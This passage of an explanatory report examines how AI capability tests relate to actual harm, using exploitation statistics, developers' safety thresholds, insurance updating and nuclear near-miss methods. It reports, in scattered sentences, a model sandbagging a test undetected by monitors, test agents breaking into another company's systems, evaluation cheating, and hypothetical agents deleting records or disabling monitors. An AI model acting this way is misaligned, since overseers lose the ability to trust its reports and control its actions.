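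Google's totals come from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and its zero-day figures from Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. If the events are independent, the 67% and 88% increases are too large to be due to chance. Both companies' figures suggest attackers have sped up most on flaws that are already public. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a security update to find what the update fixed, then attacking people who haven't installed it.

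This is probably the best evidence so far that a capability gain has led to more attacks, because the type of attack that grew fastest is one that AI should make easier. It isn't conclusive, since Rapid7, a security company, found that exploited high-severity flaws had already doubled from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Exploitation counts also depend on which flaws security firms catalogue. VulnCheck links the growth in its figures since 2024 to security firms that began assigning ID numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, the add-ons for a popular website-building program. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, now account for a third of the flaws in its count.

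Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several catalogues, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. It lists 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month. VulnCheck's figure for the first six months averages 83 a month. The catalogues differ, but these figures show no sign of a surge in exploited flaws in July and August to match the surge in published ones.

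A rise in exploitation may still come. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck counted, attackers first used 148 more than a year after publication. Some of the flaws published in autumn 2026 will lead to attacks in 2027 or later, and VulnCheck considers it too early to judge whether exploitation will catch up.

#### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to attract attackers. It looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall figure of 1.4%.

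The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, and recently published flaws have had less time to be attacked. Without the 148 flaws that were more than a year old, it drops to about 1.0%. The percentage for AI-found flaws is based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. AI-found flaws may therefore be anywhere from somewhat less likely to twice as likely as others to be attacked.

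Counts of attack code are an even less reliable sign of danger. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, close to their total for all of 2025. But Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common, and that the team's most common reason for rejecting a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

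### Faster attacks and slower repairs

Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw differ by a factor of nearly 200. VulnCheck's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Risk & Insurance reports that Gallagher Re cites a mean of roughly 10 hours in 2026, down from more than two years in 2018.

These figures can't describe the same set of flaws. In VulnCheck's data, 11% of exploited flaws had been public for more than four years, so the mean would exceed 160 days even if attackers had exploited all the others immediately. A 10-hour mean must leave out most old flaws. If it covers only flaws published in the same year, exploitation in recent years will also look faster than it is, because a flaw published in 2026 but first exploited in 2029 is not yet in the data.

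Still, the measures show the same trend. Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. Pogorelec (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure.

Meanwhile, defenders have become slower to install patches. The median time rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual study of data breaches. An attacker who is ready on day five would have more than five weeks to get into a typical company. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of the breaches in the study.

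Some flaws have no patch to install. Garrity tracked 1,611 flaws that Anthropic's models had found with a 90-day deadline for disclosure. By 21 July 2026, developers had released patches for 27 of them. AI can find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them, and people also lack time to assess them. Since April 2026, the US national vulnerability database has prioritized flaws that attackers are known to use or that affect government or critical software, and it no longer schedules analysis of the rest (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*).

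This backlog matters to a forecaster because it is possible harm that attack counts don't include. A capability gain can add to the backlog quickly, but the number of attacks depends on how many criminals have the time and motive to exploit that backlog. So a period with few attacks would be weak evidence that the gain was harmless.

The number of exploited flaws is also only an indirect measure of financial loss, because one flaw might affect ten companies or ten thousand, and some of them will stop the attack in time. Ransomware payments and insurance claims measure losses more directly, but many factors besides AI affect them. Cyber insurers' losses jumped at the start of the 2020s, before language models could have given criminals much help, so a similar jump after a capability gain would not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

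### Severity is not likelihood

Security teams have long had to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first, and their experience is useful to anyone inferring risk from a capability score. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how complicated an attack would be and what access the attacker would need beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical.

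CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not whether attackers will use it. In Epoch AI's data for the first half of 2026, 16,799 flaws, or 48% of the total, were rated high or critical. Attackers began using 495 flaws in that period, so there were at least 34 severe flaws for every one newly exploited. CyberScoop reports that some defenders now rely less on CVSS and focus on flaws that attackers are known to use.

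FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* defines as a modelled probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. EPSS and CVSS can easily rank flaws differently. If one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and another has a score of 6.5 and a 20% chance, the second is 200 times as likely to be exploited. But if an attack through the first would cost $50 million and an attack through the second $100,000, the expected losses are $50,000 and $20,000, so the first deserves more attention. A defender needs to know both likelihood and cost, and CVSS gives neither directly.

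A test of an AI model's hacking skill is more like CVSS, which scores how severe a flaw is, than EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to use it. The test measures what someone could do with the model under certain conditions. Flaws found by AI show how much potential and actual use can differ. About half of them let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, but attackers have so far used only about one in 75.

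An AI version of EPSS would estimate the probability that somebody will use a given model for a given kind of attack in the next month. This may be feasible for ordinary cybercrime, because forecasters could soon check their estimates. If they gave 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them within 30 days, and a count of 10 or 200 would show that the forecasts were badly off. The official worried about the power grid can't check forecasts this way, because there are no successful AI-enabled attacks on the grid to compare them with.

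A US government directive already combines the two kinds of information. According to VulnCheck, it gives agencies as little as three days to patch a flaw, depending on whether attackers are using it, whether they could automate the attack, how much control the attack would give them and whether the system is exposed to the internet. An insurer could similarly consider a model's capabilities alongside who has access to the model and what the client has connected to it.

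### Fraud that victims may not recognise

Fraud should be a good test of the proxy, because AI can imitate voices and faces and write persuasive messages, and the losses are in money, but official counts of AI fraud depend on somebody noticing the AI. If the true number of AI-assisted frauds doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, but the fakes improved so much that victims recognised 10% of them instead of 30%, the official count would fall from 3,000 to 2,000. A publicity campaign about cloned voices could raise the count while the crime itself was declining.

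Total fraud losses avoid the labelling problem but mix AI's effect with everything else criminals and banks do. A fairer test would compare types of fraud. If a good voice-cloning tool became freely available and telephone impersonation then rose by 60%, while frauds that don't benefit from voice cloning rose by 20%, the difference would be a rough estimate of the tool's effect. It would only be rough partly because some criminals may have switched from one type of fraud to the other.

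### Biological attack

There are no losses from biological attack to compare with capability, and their absence proves very little. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the yearly probability of a major human-caused epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched virologists on the troubleshooting test. No such epidemic has occurred in the 20 months since o3 did so, but that was the likely outcome at either probability.

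The chance of 20 months without an event is 99.5% if the true probability is 0.3% a year, and 97.5% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 50.5%. The clean record is therefore almost no evidence about whether the experts were right to expect a fivefold increase.

The record in cybersecurity, where discoveries of flaws surged and attacks grew much less, is also a poor reason for reassurance about deliberate epidemics. Criminals who break into computers already had more usable flaws than they needed, so extra ones made a limited difference. In contrast, few people can start an epidemic, because making and spreading a pathogen is hard. If AI removed that obstacle, harm might follow the gain in capability much more closely than it has in cybercrime.

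## Capability thresholds as triggers for action

If a model could help novices start an epidemic, restricting it only after people had died would be too late. Some developers and governments therefore use capability thresholds, which require a developer to put specified safeguards in place once a model reaches a specified level of capability, even if the model has never harmed anyone. Setting a threshold requires judging in advance that the risk above it is too high without safeguards, but doesn't require an exact estimate of that risk.

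### OpenAI's framework, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because each could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The decision then goes through five steps:

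1. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
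4. If the model has crossed, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work.
5. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI's stated policy is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

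Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to start before a model reaches the threshold. If the work takes six months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 during that work, so the developer should start when models are at a little under a third of the threshold. OpenAI commits to starting once a model looks likely to cross the threshold.

OpenAI first faced the Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, had performed so well in early tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The framework has no automatic response to such a result, and the advisory group could have asked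 for more research instead. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have run under the old controls for another three and a half weeks.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence for the classification came from two tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones. Astra also did well on that version, and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later.

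Readers of the words "halt further development" might have expected a longer pause. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Restarting then may have been reasonable, since the new controls were in place, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards were sufficient because OpenAI has never put a number on "sufficiently". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI has further filters behind those refusals, but nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% is enough.

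Anthropic had faced the same problem in February and handled it differently. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

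### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, used to contain a stronger promise than OpenAI's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

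Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This argument is sound if rivals are close behind and would carry on regardless, but weaker if the developer has a long lead or if its pause would push others to stop. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

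The official doesn't have to go that far, but should not assume that a company will honor a voluntary threshold. If a safeguard would halve the risk and there is a 70% chance that the company keeps it when it becomes expensive, the expected reduction is 35%. The reduction is smaller still if companies are most likely to drop a safeguard when the danger is greatest.

A company can also pause without having promised to. Anthropic made clear in April that it could still do so, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November it voluntarily stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could catch up. This is some evidence that the company still exercised restraint after the February change. But forecasters need to know in advance what a developer will do, and nobody could have predicted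 the November pause from the policy.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in April 2026 and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It described the first change as a clarification and said the second made the threshold better match the danger it had in mind. Both explanations are plausible, and a badly worded threshold is worth fixing. But a company that can change a threshold at any time can do so just as a model is about to reach it.

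### Compute as a proxy for a proxy

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their developers used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train them, and it places stricter duties on those developers. The threshold applies without a capability test, so it uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

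Compute is attractive because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training a model of the same size on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

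A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. If the capability took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, it would take 10²⁵ in 2025 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so the compute it needs would go from well above the threshold to below it within two years. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could already unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

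The second substitution, of capability for harm, has the same weakness as any capability score, because harm also depends on use, intent and safeguards. If 80% of the models above the threshold had a dangerous capability, and 10% of those went on to cause serious harm, only 8% of the models above the threshold would cause serious harm. The threshold would then be a poor basis for banning models but might be good enough for deciding which ones to test. OpenAI keeps these two purposes apart. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, depends on compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

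### Should the limit be on risk itself?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of limit:

| Limit on | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure, and known early | Very imperfect guide to risk | Choosing which models to examine |
| Capability | Better guide to risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk | May not keep risk acceptable | Main trigger for safeguards |
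| Risk | States directly how much harm is acceptable | Estimates are still highly unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds |

Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers don't confirm such figures by observation alone. By the rule of three, confirming the aviation limit would take three billion flight-hours without a failure. They rely instead on models, which they can base on the failure rates of individual parts.

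Because AI risk estimates are so much weaker, Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mostly indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Developers then only need to test for that capability.

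Numbers from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk can illustrate how to set such a threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points in the yearly probability of a major human-caused epidemic. The median expert expected that probability to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 points is six times the limit. With DNA screening and strong model protections, the expected probability was 0.4%, an increase of 0.1 points, which is within the limit. The regulator would therefore make matching the virologists on the test the capability threshold, and screening and model protections the required safeguards.

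One difficulty in this example is that a developer can protect its own model but can't make every DNA supplier screen orders. Another is that the threshold may well have been too low, because o3 had already reached it before the laboratory trial, and the trial didn't show that models made novices more successful.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable, but gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Someone must also decide how to weigh benefits against harms, and they think regulators have more legitimacy to do that than companies.

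Since 2024, researchers have made more progress than developers in quantifying risk. SaferAI's cyber models and the surveys on worms and epidemics estimate the probability and size of harm, though none of them establishes how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size but no probability. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports that are supposed to "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words. These include the claims that expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) is "low" and that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another could take it to mean one in 1,000, a 50-fold difference.

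### The June 2026 restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to switch off both models for every customer. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns.

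Capability was not the only reason for the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. How a developer handles vulnerabilities is a legitimate consideration, since the danger from a capable model depends on its safeguards and on how its developer responds when someone finds a weakness in them.

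There is a good case for acting quickly, because a government can restore access in a few weeks, as this one did, but an attacker who has used the model to find a flaw will still know about it.

But the order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent, and it shut out companies that wanted to use the models to repair their software. It may also have done little to stop attackers, who could have switched to another model. GPT-5.5 was 3.8 points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, and it had come close to matching Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest hacking tasks. A published threshold would have given Anthropic a chance to prepare and other developers a better idea of what might trigger a similar order.

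Nobody can tell from the eighteen days without a major attack whether the government was right, because we would expect the same result whether the order prevented an attack or there was none to prevent.

### False alarms and misses

A decision-maker can still compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if harm follows, s the share of that loss that acting prevents, and p the probability of harm if nobody acts. Acting saves p × s × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

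p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 billion, the possible loss is $200 billion, and the delay would prevent half of it:

| | No harm was coming | Harm was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $1 billion | $101 billion |
| Wait | $0 | $200 billion |

The break-even probability is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 1%. At that probability, the official should be willing to accept 99 false alarms for every real one. If the possible loss were $20 million, the same delay would never be worthwhile, because it would cost 100 times as much as it could save. The accountants' insurer is closer to the second case and can usually wait for claims.

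A rough estimate of p is sometimes enough. If the official's best guess is 2% and could be wrong by a factor of four either way, the range is 0.5% to 8%. That range includes the break-even point, so the estimate doesn't settle the decision. If the possible loss is $2 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. The whole range is then above it, so better forecasting would not change the decision.

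However, the cost of acting is easy to underestimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. If the delay in the example also led to $5 billion in damage from attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model, the cost of acting would be $6 billion and the break-even probability 6%.

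Developers and the public also have different break-even points. A company that delays a release bears most of the cost, but if the release leads to a catastrophe, it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose it would pay the full $1 billion for the delay but only $10 billion of the $200 billion loss. Its break-even probability is then 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20%, against 1% for society as a whole. A well-meaning company might still act at 1%, but its competitors and shareholders will push it towards 20%.

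OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but they still let the least careful developer lower the minimum safeguards for everyone else.

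### When a release or a price depends on the score

A capability measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a hacking test, and a company that sells tax software benefits from a high score on a reliability test.

A developer can keep a model's reported score below a threshold without cheating outright. Suppose it must add expensive safeguards if a model scores 80% or more on a test. The model's true level is 82%, but chance typically moves each result by about three points. A single run then has about a one-in-four chance of falling below 80%. If staff run five equally defensible versions of the test and report the lowest result, the chance rises to about three in four. Staff can also put less effort into getting the model to perform well, which is difficult to detect from outside. OpenAI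 found that Astra, when instructed to do worse on a test, could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

Outside testers can help by choosing the tasks and the amount of effort, but they still need the developer's cooperation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated model behaviour that press coverage described as cheating. An independent evaluator is more credible than the developer on such a judgment. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

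Some newer arrangements give outsiders more freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies at intervals instead of single models before release, so less depends on any one score and developers have less reason to influence it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations that work inside the company, with protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw, as Anthropic did from its commitment to pause.

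Insurers can protect their own tests more easily because they decide whether to offer cover. If the tax software's maker saw the 400 test returns and tuned the system to them, the error rate on those returns might fall from 1% to 0.25%. The insurer's estimate of the expected cost would then fall from $20,000 to $5,000 a year, although the system would make as many mistakes as before in its real work. To prevent this, the insurer can draw a new sample from the firm's recent returns at each renewal, keep it secret until the test, and have its own staff mark the results.

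## Revising the estimate as near misses and losses arrive

When a policy comes up for renewal, the insurer has a year of claims as well as its test results. Suppose it had estimated from the tests that a group of clients would make two claims a year, and they made none. The usual method is to treat the original estimate as if it were some number of years of past data, then add the new year to it. The revised estimate falls below two but stays above zero, because the year without claims is evidence of lower risk but could also be luck.

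### Adding claims to an estimate

Statisticians call this calculation the gamma–Poisson update. "Poisson" refers to the assumption that events are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, and "gamma" to the curve that describes how uncertain the forecaster is about that rate. The arithmetic doesn't need the curve:

new estimate = (events the old estimate stands for + events observed) ÷ (years it is worth + years observed)

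If the estimate of two claims a year is worth one year of data, it stands for two claims in one year. After a year without claims, the total is two claims in two years, so the new estimate is 1. After a year with three claims, the total is five in two years, or 2.5. An estimate worth four years stands for eight claims in four years, so it moves less:

| Weight of the original estimate | 90% range it implies | After a year with no claims | After a year with three claims |
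|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 to 4.7 a year | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Four years | 1.0 to 3.3 a year | 1.6 | 2.2 |

An insurer can choose the weight by comparing the model's uncertainty with these ranges. In the earlier four-factor risk model, the total was uncertain by a factor of four either way. That is roughly as wide as the range in the first row, so an estimate of two claims a year from such a model should get about one year's weight. An insurer who gave it four years' weight would be claiming much more certainty than the model supports.

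Actuaries have long used an equivalent formula, which the textbook chapter *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives as:

new premium = Z × claims experience + (1 − Z) × old premium

Here Z is the credibility factor, usually between 0 and 1. In the gamma–Poisson case, it equals the years observed divided by the sum of the years observed and the years the old estimate is worth. After one year of claims, Z is 1/2 if the old estimate is worth one year and 1/5 if it is worth four. With three claims, the second case gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, as before. A study note from the Society of Actuaries shows that the two methods match exactly for this kind of claim count. The old premium normally comes from other clients' claims, but an insurer can use a capability-based estimate instead.

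The same method helps the official worried about the power grid much less. Suppose a risk model puts the rate of successful attacks at 0.02 a year, with a range just as wide in proportion. That estimate carries the same weight as two attacks observed in 100 years. A year without an attack lowers it to 2 ÷ 101, or 0.0198, and a year with one raises it to 3 ÷ 101, or about 0.03. After a real attack, the official should probably revise the estimate by more than that, because the attackers may have used a route that the risk model left out, and the method can only adjust the rate, not add the route.

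### Counting use and discounting old data

The simple update gives every year equal weight, but clients may use AI three times as much this year as last year. The insurer can correct for this by counting tax returns instead of years. Suppose it estimates two claims per 10,000 returns and gives that estimate the same weight as data from 10,000 returns. Its clients then draft 30,000 returns and make three claims. The total is five claims in 40,000 returns, or 1.25 per 10,000. Counting by year would have raised the estimate from 2 to 2.5 claims a year, even though the claim rate per return was lower than expected. If clients draft 60,000 returns next year, the insurer should expect 7.5 claims, three times the yearly estimate.

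A good measure of use is often hard to find. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts self-driving car incidents per mile, using the distances that California requires companies to report for their test cars. For deepfakes, it had to rely instead on the number of people who had starred eight popular tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a sort of bookmark, so it is a loose guide to how many fraudsters use a tool.

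The other correction gives older data less weight as clients replace their models. Suppose the insurer's initial estimate is two claims a year, weighted as one year of data, and it then records four claims, two, and none over three years of steady use. That makes eight claims in four years, so the estimate stays at two a year. If each year instead counts half as much as the year after it, the three-year record shrinks to two claims (4 × ¼ + 2 × ½) in 1.75 years. Adding the initial estimate gives four claims in 2.75 years, or about 1.45 a year.

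With this discount, a record of any length counts for no more than two years. Trout and colleagues expect AI loss data to lose its value in months, which would justify a steeper discount. If each year counts a quarter as much as the next, the limit is one and a third years. But a steep discount also makes the estimate more volatile, because a single unlucky year can then make up most of the record. The discount should depend on how quickly clients change models, which the insurer can ask them.

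A year without claims gives an insurer little evidence about a capability that became available last month, because the capability was available for only one of the twelve months. If the insurer's earlier estimate was two claims a year, and it carries as much weight as one year of data, a month without a claim lowers it only to 1.85. Reporting delays weaken the evidence further. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. If delays are exponentially distributed with that average, only about 8% of last month's incidents would have been reported by now, and a month without reports would lower the estimate only to 1.99.

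When a new model makes new kinds of work possible, an insurer should make a new capability-based estimate for that work instead of carrying over its old one. It should keep using its claims record for jobs that haven't changed.

### How the nuclear regulator grades near misses

Catastrophes are too rare for their record to be much help, but the events that could lead to them are more common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from such events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to the inquiry into Three Mile Island and to a 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study that recommended using the study's methods to analyse real events.

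Analysts start with a computer model of the plant where the event happened. They set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, leave the other parts at their usual failure rates, and calculate the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators, each of which fails one time in 100. If both fail, the operators have a one-in-ten chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. If one generator had already broken down, the chance would be one in 1,000.

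Real events differ this much too. In July 2024 the South Texas 1 reactor lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance of core damage from that event at four in a million. Catawba 2 lost outside power in 1996 while one of its emergency generators could not supply the plant, and the NRC put the chance at two in a thousand, 500 times higher.

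The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least one in a million. Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Reviewers set aside 141 of them as minor and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so a count of near misses would have been a poor measure of danger.

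The official can use near misses in a similar way by splitting the estimate in two:

rate of attacks that succeed = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a successful attack

Suppose the official expects 20 break-ins a year to power companies' control systems, and a risk model gives each one a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a major blackout. The estimated risk of a major blackout is then 2% a year. The next year, there are 60 break-ins and no blackout. If the official gives the original estimate of 20 the same weight as one year of data, the new estimate is (20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 40 break-ins a year, and the estimated risk doubles to 4%. If the official had counted only blackouts, they would have lowered the risk estimate to 1.98%.

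The calculation still depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which a year of break-ins without a blackout hardly tests. The rise from 20 to 60 could also mean that power companies got better at spotting intruders. Poor monitoring could likewise hide break-ins. Rosanes (2026) notes in *Why a clean incident history is a poor proxy for cyber readiness* that a clean record may reflect the quality of a company's monitoring more than its security.

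### What would count as a near miss for AI

Suppose an AI agent at the accountancy firm tries to delete a client's records, and a permission check stops it. An analyst would treat the attempt as certain and estimate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed. If the check fails one time in 50 and the backup one time in 20, the attempt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the records for good. For loss of control, a near miss might be a model switching off one monitor before another catches it.

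Such figures are harder to defend than the NRC's because AI safeguards may well fail together. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100 and their errors are independent, one action in 10,000 gets past both. But if the second monitor uses a similar model and misses half of what the first one misses, one in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many. Developers can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same test cases, though a system trying to hide its actions may find gaps the tests didn't include. The analysis also goes out of date faster, because an AI developer may replace both the agent and its monitors within months, while the NRC can use the same model of a plant for years.

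Somebody also has to record the near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI, although other high-risk industries do so routinely. Automatic monitoring would not be enough, because people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in an analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that a company catches before the system acts on them. With such logs, a forecaster could estimate separately how often a system fails and how often a failure does harm.

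Deciding which events belong in the log is hard. AI providers' filters constantly flag and block requests, most of which were probably never close to causing a disaster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter test. A developer would first set out its argument that a system is safe, and an event would count as an incident if it weakened a claim in that argument. For example, a novice using the system to make and spread malware would weaken the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if the malware did little damage. This test would pick out relevant events for the official, but a developer that made only vague claims would have few incidents to report.

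Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Suppose an insurer gives the estimate of two events a year the same weight as one year of data, and over the next year one faulty update harms 500 clients. The new estimate is 1.5 events a year if the update counts as one event and 251 if it counts as 500. This calculation assumes that events are independent, so the insurer should count the faulty update once when estimating frequency and include all 500 clients in the cost.

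### Where the data will come from

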